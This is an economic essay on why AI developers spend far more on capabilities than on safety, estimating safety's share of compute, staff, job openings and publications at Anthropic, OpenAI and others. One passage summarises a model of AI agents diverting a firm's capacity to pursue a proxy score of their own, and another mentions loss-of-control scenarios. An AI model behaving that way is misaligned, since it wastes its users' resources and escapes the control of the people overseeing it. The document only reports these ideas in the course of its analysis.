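# Why AI labs spend far more on capabilities than safety: the externality account and its measured size

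## What safety spending means and what the externality account claims

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are companies that train AI systems at or near the highest current level of capability. They put far more computing power, money and staff into making their systems more capable than into making them safe. For example, Anthropic estimated that in one week of July 2026, safety work used about 6% of its research compute (computing capacity for research and development rather than for serving customers), according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

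A common explanation for the imbalance, the externality account, is that a company building a powerful system keeps much of the reward, while much of the damage from a serious failure would fall on other people. The company therefore has less reason to prevent that damage than society as a whole does. Economists call costs that fall on other people externalities.

### Capability work, safety work and the work in between

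Capability work is research and training meant to make AI systems able to do more. The simplest example is a larger training run, in which the developer trains a bigger model, or trains on more data, with more chips, and usually gets a model that is better at most tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment with more than 100 expert contributors, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars and finds that such costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020.

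Safety work is research, testing and safeguards meant to make AI systems less likely to cause harm. For example, before a model is released, evaluators check whether it could help someone mount a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. These tests don't make the model better at anything customers pay for, but the results can change what the developer does. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies could not rule out that their new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, so they released them with extra safeguards.

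Much of what developers do fits neither description cleanly. In training on human feedback, for example, people compare a model's answers, and further training pushes the model towards the kind they preferred. People tend to prefer answers that are useful and answers that are not toxic or reckless, so this training encourages both. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that reinforcement learning, the broader training stage that includes human feedback, teaches models to solve science problems and write code, and also to be honest and harmless. Such mixed-purpose work makes a system both safer and more useful, so an accountant could record it as either safety or capabilities spending.

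Researchers differ on how to classify work that serves both safety and capabilities. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, an economic model of what AI companies and their business customers spend on safety, treats training on human feedback as a safety investment. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies publish how they divide their compute, and they count anything with a positive effect on capabilities as capability compute, even if it also helps safety. This rule suits their aim of letting outsiders verify a slowdown, because a company under a limit on capability compute would have a strong incentive to relabel its projects as safety work.

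Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, prefer to err in the same direction. They note that the simplest robust rule would be to count everything an AI company does as capability work. They choose a narrower rule, partly so that companies under a limit can still use their remaining compute to improve safety.

The safety share, meaning safety work as a percentage of a stated total, can depend more on the rule for classifying research than on the research itself. Dean and Larsen illustrate their proposal with a hypothetical company that uses 64% of its compute for capability research and 4% for other research. If all of the other research is safety work, the safety share is 4 parts in 68 of research compute, or about 6%. If a quarter of the capability research is really mixed-purpose and is counted as safety work, the share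 rises to 20 parts in 68, or 29%, although the company's projects have not changed. The share also depends on the total used, since the original 4 parts are 6% of research compute but only 4% of all the company's compute, which includes compute for serving customers.

### What an externality is

An externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people other than the one who decides. For example, smoke from a household's wood stove might do $500 of damage a year next door, in spoiled laundry and doctor's visits. If a filter that stops the smoke costs $200 a year, buying it would save the street as a whole $300 a year. But the household would pay for the filter and only the neighbours would benefit, so a household that considers only its own budget won't buy one.

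The household means no harm and may know exactly what the smoke does. Even if breathing some of the smoke itself cost the household $50 a year, it would still not buy the filter.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on the race to build very powerful AI, traces the standard concern about externalities to the economist Arthur Pigou's work of 1920. It adds that the problem is different when the possible harm is a catastrophe, because the losses may be correlated across the companies that take the risk and nobody knows the odds. The neighbours can add up the damage the stove does each winter, but a disaster that has never happened has no past damage to add up.

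The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) classes many potential harms from AI as externalities, alongside environmental pollution and tobacco.

### The account as an argument

Stated as premises and a conclusion, the account runs as follows.

1. The developer captures the gains from a powerful system.
2. Part of the harm that the system may cause falls on others.
3. In deciding what to spend on safety work, the developer weighs only the part that falls on itself.
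4. So it spends less on safety work than society would want.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) sums up the first two premises in its claim that firms that deploy AI agents without verifying them "capture private gains while socializing systemic risk".

Premise 1 is too strong, since users, patients and scientists also gain from capable systems. The conclusion still holds, because underspending on safety follows from premises 2 and 3 regardless of who gains. Premise 1 helps explain the other half of the imbalance, which is why labs spend so much on capabilities.

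Premise 3 concerns behaviour and is the easiest to misread. The developer does bear part of the harm, including lost customers, a damaged reputation and any damages a court makes it pay. It can therefore do a good deal of safety work for selfish reasons and still do too little. The premise also doesn't have to hold exactly. Managers who care somewhat about strangers will spend more on safety than they would from self-interest alone, which reduces the shortfall.

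The externality account also has an unstated condition, that extra safety work must reduce the harm to others by more than it costs. If the stove filter cost $600 a year, the neighbours would still suffer from the smoke, but the street as a whole, including the household, would be better off without the filter.

### Who would bear the loss

The externality account covers three kinds of harm: systemic failure, misuse and loss of control. The labels vary. Bengio and colleagues classify loss of control as a malfunction and use "systemic risks" for broad social effects, such as those on jobs. The share of the harm that falls on people other than the developer varies by kind.

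**Systemic failure** here means one fault that does damage in many places at once. Bengio and colleagues observe that applications in healthcare, finance and education now rely on a small number of models, so a single vulnerability can cause simultaneous failures in several sectors. Patients and account holders would bear much of the loss, and the businesses that built on the model would bear some. Most of those patients have no contract with the developer and may not know which model their hospital uses.

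Developers bear some of the loss from accidents indirectly, through lower fees. Tsoy gives the example of travel agencies that use a chatbot, which might give customers unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. In the basic version of the model, the agency alone pays for such accidents, but the developer still has a reason to prevent them because an agency will pay a higher fee for a safer AI model. However, the developer has already spent the money on safety when it negotiates the fee, and the bargaining leaves part of the benefit with the agencies. The developer may therefore invest too little, though more than nothing. Tsoy's model covers everyday accidents like these and leaves out catastrophic risks, for which a higher fee is a much less plausible remedy.

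**Misuse** is harm that someone does deliberately with the help of an AI system, and its victims are usually strangers to the developer. When a person uses a model to make non-consensual intimate images, the person in the pictures suffers psychologically and socially. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* warns that models able to find software vulnerabilities make it more important to protect hospitals and the energy grid. A successful attack would harm the people who depend on them.

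*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) gives a formula for this externality, for a firm that deploys capable AI and may suffer a security breach. Let *p* be the probability of a breach and *L* the firm's own loss if one happens. The firm counts an expected loss of *p* × *L*. If outsiders lose *e* times as much as the firm does, the expected loss to everyone is (1 + *e*) × *p* × *L*. When *e* is 4, the firm counts a fifth of the total expected loss. In the model, such a firm may deploy less AI than it would in a world without breaches, only to protect itself, and still deploy more than is best for society, so evidence that a company is cautious does not show that it is cautious enough.

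**Loss of control** means scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that current systems lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas. In the worst versions, everyone bears the loss, including the developer's owners and staff.

A catastrophe that would also kill the people who run the company is an awkward case for the externality account, because they would seem to have all the incentive they need to prevent it. The usual reply is that they would suffer only a minute part of the total harm. A company of 5,000 people in a world of eight billion would account for less than one death in a million, but it would keep a large share of the gains if things went well. A selfish executive might accept a small chance of dying in exchange for enormous wealth, on terms that the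 rest of the world would refuse. This reply works only if the executive thinks the chance is small. If the chance were high enough, self-interest alone would make anyone stop, and a developer that continued would have to be mistaken about the danger or convinced that stopping would change nothing.

Milder failures of control can also harm other firms. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models AI agents that divert some of a firm's AI capacity from useful work to pursuing a proxy score of their own. The firm loses that work, so it has reason to take the loss into account. But as agents divert more capacity across the economy, a common loss that cuts the income of all firms becomes more likely. Investors in any one firm may not take this added risk into account.

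### The International AI Safety Report 2026 on incentives

Bengio and colleagues describe four groups of obstacles to managing AI risk: market failures, gaps in scientific understanding, unequal access to information, and weak institutions and coordination. They write that market dynamics "may create a mismatch between company incentives and socially optimal levels" of risk mitigation. The socially optimal level is the point at which spending one more dollar on prevention would avert exactly one dollar of harm, counting harm to everyone.

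They expect the mismatch where harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, because the company is then less likely to bear the cost. A thousand people who each lose a little seldom sue, and a victim who cannot show which design choice caused the injury may not win. They add that competition makes the problem worse, since a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival.

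The passage gives no estimate of how big the mismatch is. The evidence behind it was thin in 2025, when the first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* acknowledged that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking and relied on economic theory and studies from other fields.

Bengio and colleagues report that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, and that 12 companies published or updated frameworks in 2025 describing how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. They find limited evidence on whether voluntary measures work in the long term. For risk management practices in general, a lack of incident reporting and monitoring makes it hard to tell how much they reduce risk or how consistently companies apply them. The voluntary measures count against a strict reading of premise 3, because nobody forces developers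 to adopt them, but nobody can yet say whether they close a tenth of the shortfall or most of it.

### Three questions that often run together

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, writes that frontier firms "continue to underinvest in safety" and gives reasons, but no figures for what the firms spend or ought to spend. Omitting these figures is common in the debate, and it merges three questions that need different evidence.

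The size of the spending gap can be counted once there is a rule for classifying mixed-purpose work and a stated total. The result may well differ depending on whether the gap is measured in compute, staff or publications, because a test for dangerous abilities can occupy skilled people for weeks while using very little compute compared with a training run.

Whether the gap is too large depends on how much harm the next dollar of safety work would prevent, which is much harder to observe than a budget. The ratio of capabilities spending to safety spending cannot settle the question. If a stove costs $3,000 and its filter costs $200, the difference in price does not show whether a second filter is worth buying.

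Even a proven shortfall in safety spending could have causes other than externalities. A developer that had to pay for all the damage it caused would still spend too little if it underestimated the danger, which is easy to do when pre-release tests predict real-world behaviour poorly. Long delays between an action and its consequences can also lead companies to neglect prevention. Friedman blames three things: firms' inability to pay for a catastrophe, a race for the lead, and regulation that lags behind the technology. Only the inability to pay is an externality in the plain sense of the stove example, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports little evidence of its traditional form among the major developers.

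What a government should do depends on why developers spend far more on capabilities than safety. Making them pay for more of the harm would raise safety spending if they are ignoring costs to others, but it would do much less if they sincerely believe the harm will not happen. In that case, funding better evidence about the risks would be more useful.

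## What companies' compute and accounts show

Outsiders know much less than developers about the size of the spending gap. For a developer, this should be the easiest of the three questions to answer, because it knows roughly how its chips are used from day to day. The most direct figure is Anthropic's 6% estimate for one week of July 2026. Most of the other evidence comes from financial documents that developers and their suppliers write for investors, and these documents group costs in other ways.

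### Anthropic's week in July

Anthropic released the estimate on September 17, 2026, a few days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on leading developers to coordinate a slowdown. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI research AI systems do themselves, how well people can oversee the company's AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company as calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". Inspectors can count chips and read their usage logs, but they have no similar way to measure how many good ideas a lab has.

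An estimated 6% of research compute went to safety work during July 13–20. Other research received about 16 times as much.

The figure depends on how Anthropic labelled its work. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, an economic model of how a developer might divide its chips, notes that the labels were best-effort. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, says that work advancing both capability and safety did not count as safety work, and that the figure leaves out a separate pool of compute for safety classifiers, which are programs that check conversations for misuse.

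Anthropic calls the estimate conservative because both rules lower it, though by how much is unknown. If a tenth of the other 94% were mixed-purpose work and Anthropic had counted it as safety, the share would have been about 15%. The mixed category could well be that large, since it would include much of reinforcement learning.

Labelling errors could also make the safety figure too high, because a project that its owner calls safety research may turn out to make models more capable. Anthropic did the labelling itself. It plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams and have them monitor figures like this one. The company describes the measurements as prototypes, and IT之家 reports that comparisons between companies still need common methods and independent checks.

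A single week can't show whether the share is rising or falling. Anthropic's total compute is growing so fast that the amount used for safety can easily rise while its share falls. Gan calculates from the company's accounts that its quarterly spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $1.39 billion to $5.56 billion in the year to mid-2026, doubling every six months. If research compute doubled, safety researchers would need twice as much compute to keep their 6% share. With the same number of chips, their share would fall to 3% even if no safety project were cut.

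### A 12% figure with two readings

News reports of the same release give a second percentage, 12%, but disagree about what it measures. IT之家 reports that safety made up 12% of the Anthropic research carried out by AI systems. EconoTimes reports that AI-driven research made up about 12% of all the company's research compute, in which case the figure doesn't measure safety research.

If IT之家's reading is right, safety's share of AI-driven research is twice its share of Anthropic's research overall. AI-driven research would also have used at most half of research compute, because 12% of anything larger would exceed the 6% that all safety work used. If EconoTimes's reading is right, safety's share of AI-driven research could be anything from zero to one half.

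A little circumstantial evidence supports EconoTimes. It reports that Anthropic discussed limiting the compute available to AI research agents, and a company considering such a limit would want to know how much the agents already use. Anthropic estimated that its Claude models led about 26% of its AI research work in August, but that figure doesn't help decide between the readings because it counts tasks rather than chips. The conflict remains unresolved, so quoting 12% as a safety share of any kind would be unsafe.

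### From research compute to all compute

Calculating safety work's share of all Anthropic's compute also requires knowing how much of that compute goes to research. Gan calculates from the company's financial statements that compute for paying customers was at most 38% of compute spending in 2025 and at most 27% in the first half of 2026. The rest, at least 62% in 2025 and at least 73% in the first half of 2026, went to research, model development, the company's own use of its models and free users.

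If the non-customer share was 73% and all of it was research, safety work took 6% of 73%, or about 4.4% of all compute. The calculation is rough for several reasons:

- Free users and internal use are not research, so the true research share may be lower than 73%. On the other hand, 73% is itself a minimum for compute outside paying customers.
- The 73% counts dollars over six months, whereas the 6% describes how Anthropic used its chips in one later week. Spending grew a great deal between the two periods, and the division of compute may have changed with it.
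- The 6% still omits classifiers and mixed-purpose work.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the industry, has estimated the share of compute spending that goes to research. Gan cites its estimate of about 60% for Anthropic in 2025, which is close to the 62% minimum for all uses other than serving paying customers that year. That suggests free and internal use were fairly small, although the 62% is only a lower bound. For OpenAI, Epoch AI estimates about three quarters in 2024 and about half in 2025.

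The table below applies Anthropic's 6% to three of these research shares. The last row is hypothetical because the 6% is not an estimate for OpenAI.

| Research as a share of all compute | Where the research share comes from | Safety work as a share of all compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 73% | Anthropic, first half of 2026, if everything outside paying customers is research | 4.4% |
| 60% | Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic in 2025 | 3.6% |
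| 50% | Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2025 | 3.0% |

The drop in research's share of OpenAI's compute shows why safety's share of total compute can be misleading. If a company kept safety at 6% of its research compute while research fell from three quarters of total compute to half, safety's share of the total would fall from 4.5% to 3%. It would fall because the company was serving more customers, even though its researchers had changed nothing.

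Even a small share of Anthropic's compute can be a large sum. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Josh You puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The 4.4% figure covers only one week, but if it held for the whole quarter, safety work used somewhat less than $440 million of compute. Anthropic spent about the same amount, $433 million, on compute for all purposes in 2023.

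### What research compute consists of

Most research compute goes to trying things out, so the 94 parts of other research are not mainly one enormous training run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies: OpenAI and two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, whose share prospectuses disclosed their spending on research compute. For each company, they estimated the cost of the final training runs, which produced the released models.

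The cost of a final training run can be estimated from the number of calculations it required. Dividing that number by the speed of the chips, reduced to allow for the time they spend waiting, gives the hours of chip time, and multiplying those hours by a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per hour gives the cost. By this estimate, final runs made up 9.6% of research compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, with wide margins of error. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute that year, so roughly $4.5 billion went to experiments, synthetic training data, basic research and models it never released.

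Safety work that uses 6% of all research compute would be more than half as large as final training runs, if those runs used about a tenth of research compute, as they did at OpenAI in 2024. Comparing safety work with "the cost of training a model" therefore makes it look much larger than comparing it with the whole research budget. The two figures come from different companies and years, so the comparison only illustrates the scale.

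Final training runs are another reason to distrust an estimate based on a single week. Suppose a company's research compute is steady through the year, and final runs use 10% of the annual total, all in the same two months. They would then take up 60% of research compute in those months. If safety work received a constant fraction of the remainder, its share of research compute would be 2.7% in those two months and 6.7% in the other ten, averaging 6% over the year. An estimate from one week could therefore be off by a factor of more than two.

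Denain and Wu measured spending rather than calculations performed. They note that experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final training runs because of failed jobs, debugging and idle time between runs. A dollar spent on experiments therefore buys fewer calculations than a dollar spent on final training. Safety research also consists largely of experiments, so its share of calculations may be lower than its share of spending.

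### The prospectus and OpenAI's accounts

A share prospectus carries legal liability for false statements, which makes it better evidence than a company's blog post. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26 ahead of its sale of shares to the public, describes an unusual legal duty that Anthropic has as a public benefit corporation. It must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects and against its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly. This duty bears directly on the premise that a developer weighs only its own losses. But it doesn't set an amount of spending, and outsiders would need figures to judge how Anthropic balances these interests.

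The prospectus is much more useful on total research costs than on safety. It supports Gan's bound on compute outside paying customers and gives the quarterly growth of compute spending. Gan quotes Anthropic's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool", which the company plans "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". A company that manages compute this way is unlikely to have an audited line item for safety. Gan instead takes the safety share from the July measurement, and concludes that developers do not yet keep the accounts needed to audit their compute.

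The prospectus helps rule out the explanation that Anthropic's share is low because it can't afford more safety work. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, Mowshowitz (2026) counts $131 billion on hand out of $141 billion raised, and a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. But the company is short of chips. It told investors that demand for compute had historically exceeded its capacity, and that it buys most of its compute under multi-year commitments made well before it uses the chips. In the short run, then, more compute for safety work means less for customers or other research.

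Gan infers from the filing that Anthropic values another hour of research above the revenue from another hour of service, because the company appears to sell less than its customers would buy in order to keep compute for research. Part of that value comes from staying ahead of rivals. The filing doesn't support a similar inference about safety research.

Some of what Anthropic gives up for safety is lost revenue, which won't appear as a cost in its accounts. The company writes that it has postponed launches and restricted early access to models while its safeguards caught up. Mowshowitz gives third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, or $5.6 billion a month. A delay that reduced sales by just 1% for one month would forgo $56 million, while a week of safety compute in that quarter would have cost about $34 million on the rough 4.4% figure. Nobody outside the company can say how long the delays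 were or what they cost. Mowshowitz thinks that in the prospectus Anthropic understates its willingness to pay real costs for safety, because it wants to look as normal as possible to investors.

The journalist Ed Zitron made OpenAI's 2025 accounts public, and the Financial Times verified them. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* relays the main figures: revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. About half of all costs went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest compute supplier and one of its investors. None of these headline figures separates research from other costs, or safety research from other research. The net loss of $60.4 billion is even less useful as a measure of effort, because about $40 billion of it came from charges below the operating line, mostly the revaluation of financial instruments as the company's value changed.

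Suppliers' filings have a similar limitation. According to SpaceX's prospectus, for example, Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for capacity in two data-centre clusters, under an agreement that runs to May 2029. Such a contract shows how much compute a developer buys, but the supplier has no reason to record whether the developer uses it to train a model or to test one.

There is even less evidence for other large developers such as Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The estimates of compute allocation that Gan uses cover only OpenAI and Anthropic, and Denain and Wu remark that companies rarely disclose how they divide their compute. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI researchers also work inside much larger businesses, so even a full research budget for the parent company would include much besides frontier AI. It is therefore unclear whether 6% is high or low for the industry. The developer that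 published a figure presents itself as unusually committed to safety, which is a reason not to assume that the others match it.

Dean and Larsen describe what a usable account of a company's compute would require. The company would log every workload with its chip-hours, the person or program that started it, and the model and data involved. It would convert different chips into a common unit, sort the workloads into categories, and estimate how much compute sat idle. It would then publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of around 30 randomly chosen projects from outside the capability category. An outside auditor would check the figures. They want the figures to go eventually into financial disclosures or another channel where misreporting carries real penalties.

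They concede that this basic method would fail against a company determined to cheat, but argue that further measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of compute, the error would be as large as the safety share that Anthropic reported. Such an audit could confirm that capability research had fallen from 64% of compute to 20%, but a rise in safety work from 4% to 6% would be hard to confirm.

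### OpenAI's promise of 20%

The best-known figure for safety compute at OpenAI comes from a pledge. In July 2023 the company promised that over the next four years it would use 20% of the compute it had secured to date for aligning superintelligence, which means getting AI systems that are much more capable than people to do what their developers intend. The pledge covered only compute secured by that date, and OpenAI has since acquired far more, so the commitment is much smaller than a fifth of the company's total compute, which is how people often remember it.

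Suppose that OpenAI had secured 100 chips by July 2023 and set 20 aside. According to an estimate by You, the company's spending on compute has grown about threefold a year. If its stock of chips grew at the same rate, the 20 chips would be 6.7% of the total after one year, 2.2% after two and 0.7% after three. OpenAI could have kept its promise and still, by 2026, have devoted a smaller share of its compute to this research than Anthropic did to safety work in July.

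The pledge was also vague about timing. It could mean a fifth of the chips the company had secured, set aside for the whole four years, or an amount of computing equal to a fifth of what the company had secured, used gradually by 2027. Without a yearly schedule, outsiders could not tell when the company had fallen behind.

OpenAI dissolved the team that was to lead the work in May 2024. Jan Leike, who had led it with Ilya Sutskever, wrote on leaving that the team had sometimes struggled for compute. Fortune reported the same month, citing unnamed people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips and that its allocation had never come close to 20%. Neither account includes the number of chips the team received, and both cover only the first ten months of a four-year promise. They also do not show how much compute OpenAI's other safety teams used,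 then or later.

More recent commitments do not specify an amount of compute for safety research. Gan describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, in which six AI and chip companies agreed to monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models, with independent auditors and a board committee overseeing the results. Because the accord sets no amount, it is easier to keep than OpenAI's pledge, but it does not help measure the gap between capabilities and safety spending.

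### Why a compute share can understate effort

Anthropic argues that its 6% figure should not be taken as a measure of its whole safety effort, because safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model. Its oversight of AI agents, for example, includes time people spend reading transcripts, which is not counted in compute. IT之家 reports that the company's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for further examination, and about 50 of those go to human reviewers.

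Westover and Sheffield treat activities that use very little compute as negligible when they define capability work. This is reasonable for their purpose, since a limit on compute is meant to slow the research that depends on it. But a measure of safety effort that ignored these activities would miss some of the most important work. For example, a researcher who spends an afternoon finding a flaw in a test of dangerous abilities may do more good than a large month-long experiment, while using almost no compute.

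Gan's model includes a simple formula for the relation between compute and results. Let *s* be the share of compute that goes to safety research, and take 5% as the starting point. The rate at which safety knowledge grows, compared with the rate at the starting point, is

½ + ½ × √(*s* / 5%).

The first half represents learning that needs no dedicated compute, such as what a company learns by studying models already in use. The second half grows with compute, but with diminishing returns. Doubling the share to 10% raises the rate of learning by only about a fifth, and quadrupling it to 20% raises the rate by half. Gan assumed these numbers for the model, and no experiment has measured them. If they are roughly right, a company with twice another's safety share may be learning only slightly faster.

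Safety's share of compute can also fall because safety work becomes more efficient. Suppose that safety classifiers take 4% of a company's compute, as in Dean and Larsen's hypothetical disclosure, and its engineers find a way to catch the same misuse with half the compute. The classifiers' share falls to 2%, but customers are no less protected. Judging companies by this share would penalise the improvement and favour a company that ran a wasteful classifier. Anthropic's 6% excludes classifiers, so a more efficient classifier wouldn't lower it, but it could still fall if researchers answered the same safety questions with less compute.

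The claim that safety research needs little compute is hard to assess because it comes from companies that decide how much compute safety researchers get. Researchers who expect a refusal may plan small experiments from the start, so their low use of chips can look like low need. Leike's complaint suggests that, at least at OpenAI, some of the demand went unmet. A company could make the claim easier to assess by publishing how often it turns down requests for chips from safety teams and from capability teams, and how long each group waits. If safety researchers got nearly everything they asked for, a 6% share would mostly reflect the kind of work they do.

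## Counting staff, publications and outside funding

If safety research needs people more than chips, safety work should take up a larger share of a developer's staff than of its compute. The best-known headcount puts safety at about 3.4% of staff at four companies, which is lower than the 6% of research compute that Anthropic estimated went to safety during one week in July. But the headcount figure is a share of all staff, including salespeople, lawyers and accountants, while the compute figure is a share of research compute only.

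### Safety staff

The headcount comes from Olson (2026), the March 18 Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, which calls its staffing figures a rough estimate. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, an anonymous summary of the column, Olson counted about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The four companies together employed more than 11,000 people.

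Companies differ widely from the average. Mentat gives about 200 safety staff at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. If those numbers belong to the same count, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had about 170 between them. Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026), another anonymous commentary on the column, puts OpenAI's workforce at about 4,500, so 200 people would be 4.4% of it. OpenAI planned to employ 8,000 people by the end of 2026 and would have needed about 155 more safety staff to keep that share.

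The share of Anthropic's staff working on safety is harder to calculate because even its total headcount is uncertain. Intelligibberish gives about 1,500 employees in March. *Anthropic has roughly 2,000 employees* (2026), a blog excerpt from an Olson column of February 5, gives the higher figure in its title. A safety team of 100 would be 6.7% of 1,500 employees or 5% of 2,000.

Mentat points out that the count does not define a safety role. Alignment researchers try to make models pursue the goals their developers intend, red-teamers attack models to find weaknesses, and trust-and-safety staff look for users who break the rules. All of them do safety work in the broad sense, but a columnist thinking of alignment research might count only the alignment researchers. A count of full-time staff also misses people who split their time between safety and other work. Ten engineers who each spend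 a day a week on safeguards do as much safety work as two full-time specialists, but they would add nothing to the 373. The estimate is therefore probably too low as a measure of all safety work.

The share is also low because the total of 11,000 employees includes people who don't do research or engineering. If half of them did, the same 373 people would be 6.8% of technical staff, close to Anthropic's share of research compute. Nobody has published that breakdown for the four companies, so the similarity may mean nothing.

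Counts of single teams are even less suitable as measures of a company's effort. OpenAI's Mission Alignment team had seven members when the company disbanded it in February 2026, Intelligibberish reports. Seven people are less than 0.2% of 4,500, but OpenAI had many other safety staff, and it moved the seven to other jobs there. In August 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported a former researcher's statement that nearly half of the company's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) had left. Those staff are a much narrower group than everyone in a safety role, so comparing their departures with the 2026 figure of 200 people does not show a recovery.

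Headcounts go out of date quickly. 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site about Anthropic's study of its workforce, reports that the company tripled in size in the year to October 2026. The share of staff working on safety could have risen or fallen a lot since Olson's column.

The same study found that by August, the AI agents that Anthropic's employees directed were working six times as many hours as the employees themselves. A headcount therefore covers a shrinking share of the labour. At a company with 5 safety researchers and 95 other staff, if the safety researchers each direct three hours of agent work for every hour of their own and the others direct six, safety accounts for 5% of the people but about 3% of the hours worked. If safety researchers instead rely on agents more than their colleagues do, the headcount understates safety's share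 of the hours. Counting hours would also be imperfect, because an hour of agent work may be worth much less than an hour of a person's time.

### Job openings

Job advertisements are public, and they change from day to day, so they can show where a company is trying to grow. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* lists a daily archive of postings from Anthropic and OpenAI, which the group was still updating in late November 2026. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, sorted the open roles of early March by function:

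| Share of open roles | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sales and related work, a year earlier | 17% | 18% |
| Sales and related work, March 2026 | 31% | 28% |
| Research, March 2026 | 12% | 7% |

The analysis has no category for safety. But it helps explain why safety's share of all staff can fall without any cut to safety teams, because both companies were adding salespeople much faster than before. Someone with the archive could re-sort the job titles and count safety roles month by month to show the trend.

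*What frontier AI labs are actually building* (2026), an anonymous website, collected 3,156 job openings at 25 companies. In May 2026 it listed 18 openings at Anthropic in safety and alignment, 48 in trust and safety, and 25 in legal and compliance. It puts these 91 roles at 21% of Anthropic's openings, which implies a total of about 430. Safety and alignment alone would then be about 4% of openings, or about 15% if safety staff also include trust and safety roles, such as finding scammers on the platform.

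The same calculation gives about 9% for both OpenAI (58 trust-and-safety roles among some 670 openings) and Google DeepMind (6 safety-and-alignment roles among 67). The match is a coincidence, because the percentages describe different jobs and a single extra posting at Google DeepMind would move its share by 1.5 percentage points.

Some trust-and-safety jobs concern very serious harms. In July 2026, Axios' *Help wanted* reported 32 openings at Anthropic for people to prevent misuse, in areas ranging from financial scams to explosives and nuclear weapons. An analyst who tries to keep a model from helping with a radiological weapon does safety work by any reasonable definition, even if the analyst works in an enforcement department rather than on a research team. That makes the 15% figure more defensible than it first appears, though a trust-and-safety category will also include people who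 deal with spam.

Job openings are an unreliable measure of staff numbers. Denain and Hutcheson note that a single advertisement may lead to one hire, ten hires or none, and that a team with 20 openings could be large and growing or not exist yet. High turnover would also produce many advertisements without any growth, and companies may recruit well-known researchers privately. Lindsay, in *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, found that Anthropic had the most safety openings of three developers and that OpenAI's alignment team was not publicly hiring. OpenAI had only seven research openings across ten named research teams. Lindsay suggests that the teams may have been full, that OpenAI may have been hiring through other channels, or that the company may have been concentrating on products. These explanations have different implications for safety, and advertisements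 are not enough to tell which is correct.

Lindsay's categories also combine AI safety with ordinary security engineering, such as protecting the company's own network. Lindsay's undated count put sales at about 40% of openings at both Anthropic and OpenAI, well above the figures from Denain and Hutcheson. The count may come from a different month, but if analysts define sales jobs this differently, they probably also disagree about safety jobs, which should be harder to define.

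### Publications

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, January 8, 2026) counts research output at three developers. It covers 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, dated 2016 to 2025, and 86 from Anthropic's, dated 2021 to 2025. For Google DeepMind, it uses the company's publications index, which starts in 2023 and contained 233 papers.

Gemini-Flash-3, a language model, used each item's title to estimate the probabilities that the item concerned safety, capabilities or something else. Finke rounded each safety probability to a yes or a no, then fitted a curve for each company to show how the proportion of yeses changed over time.

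The safety share fell at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at Google DeepMind. Finke presents the shares as curves over time rather than one percentage for each company, and a cross-post of the study adds that the confidence intervals overlap or nearly do. The decline at Anthropic was the clearest result, and Finke called it the biggest surprise in the data because people in the AI safety community generally believe that Anthropic devotes the most resources to safety. Finke concluded that people judging only by output might now rank Anthropic level with OpenAI.

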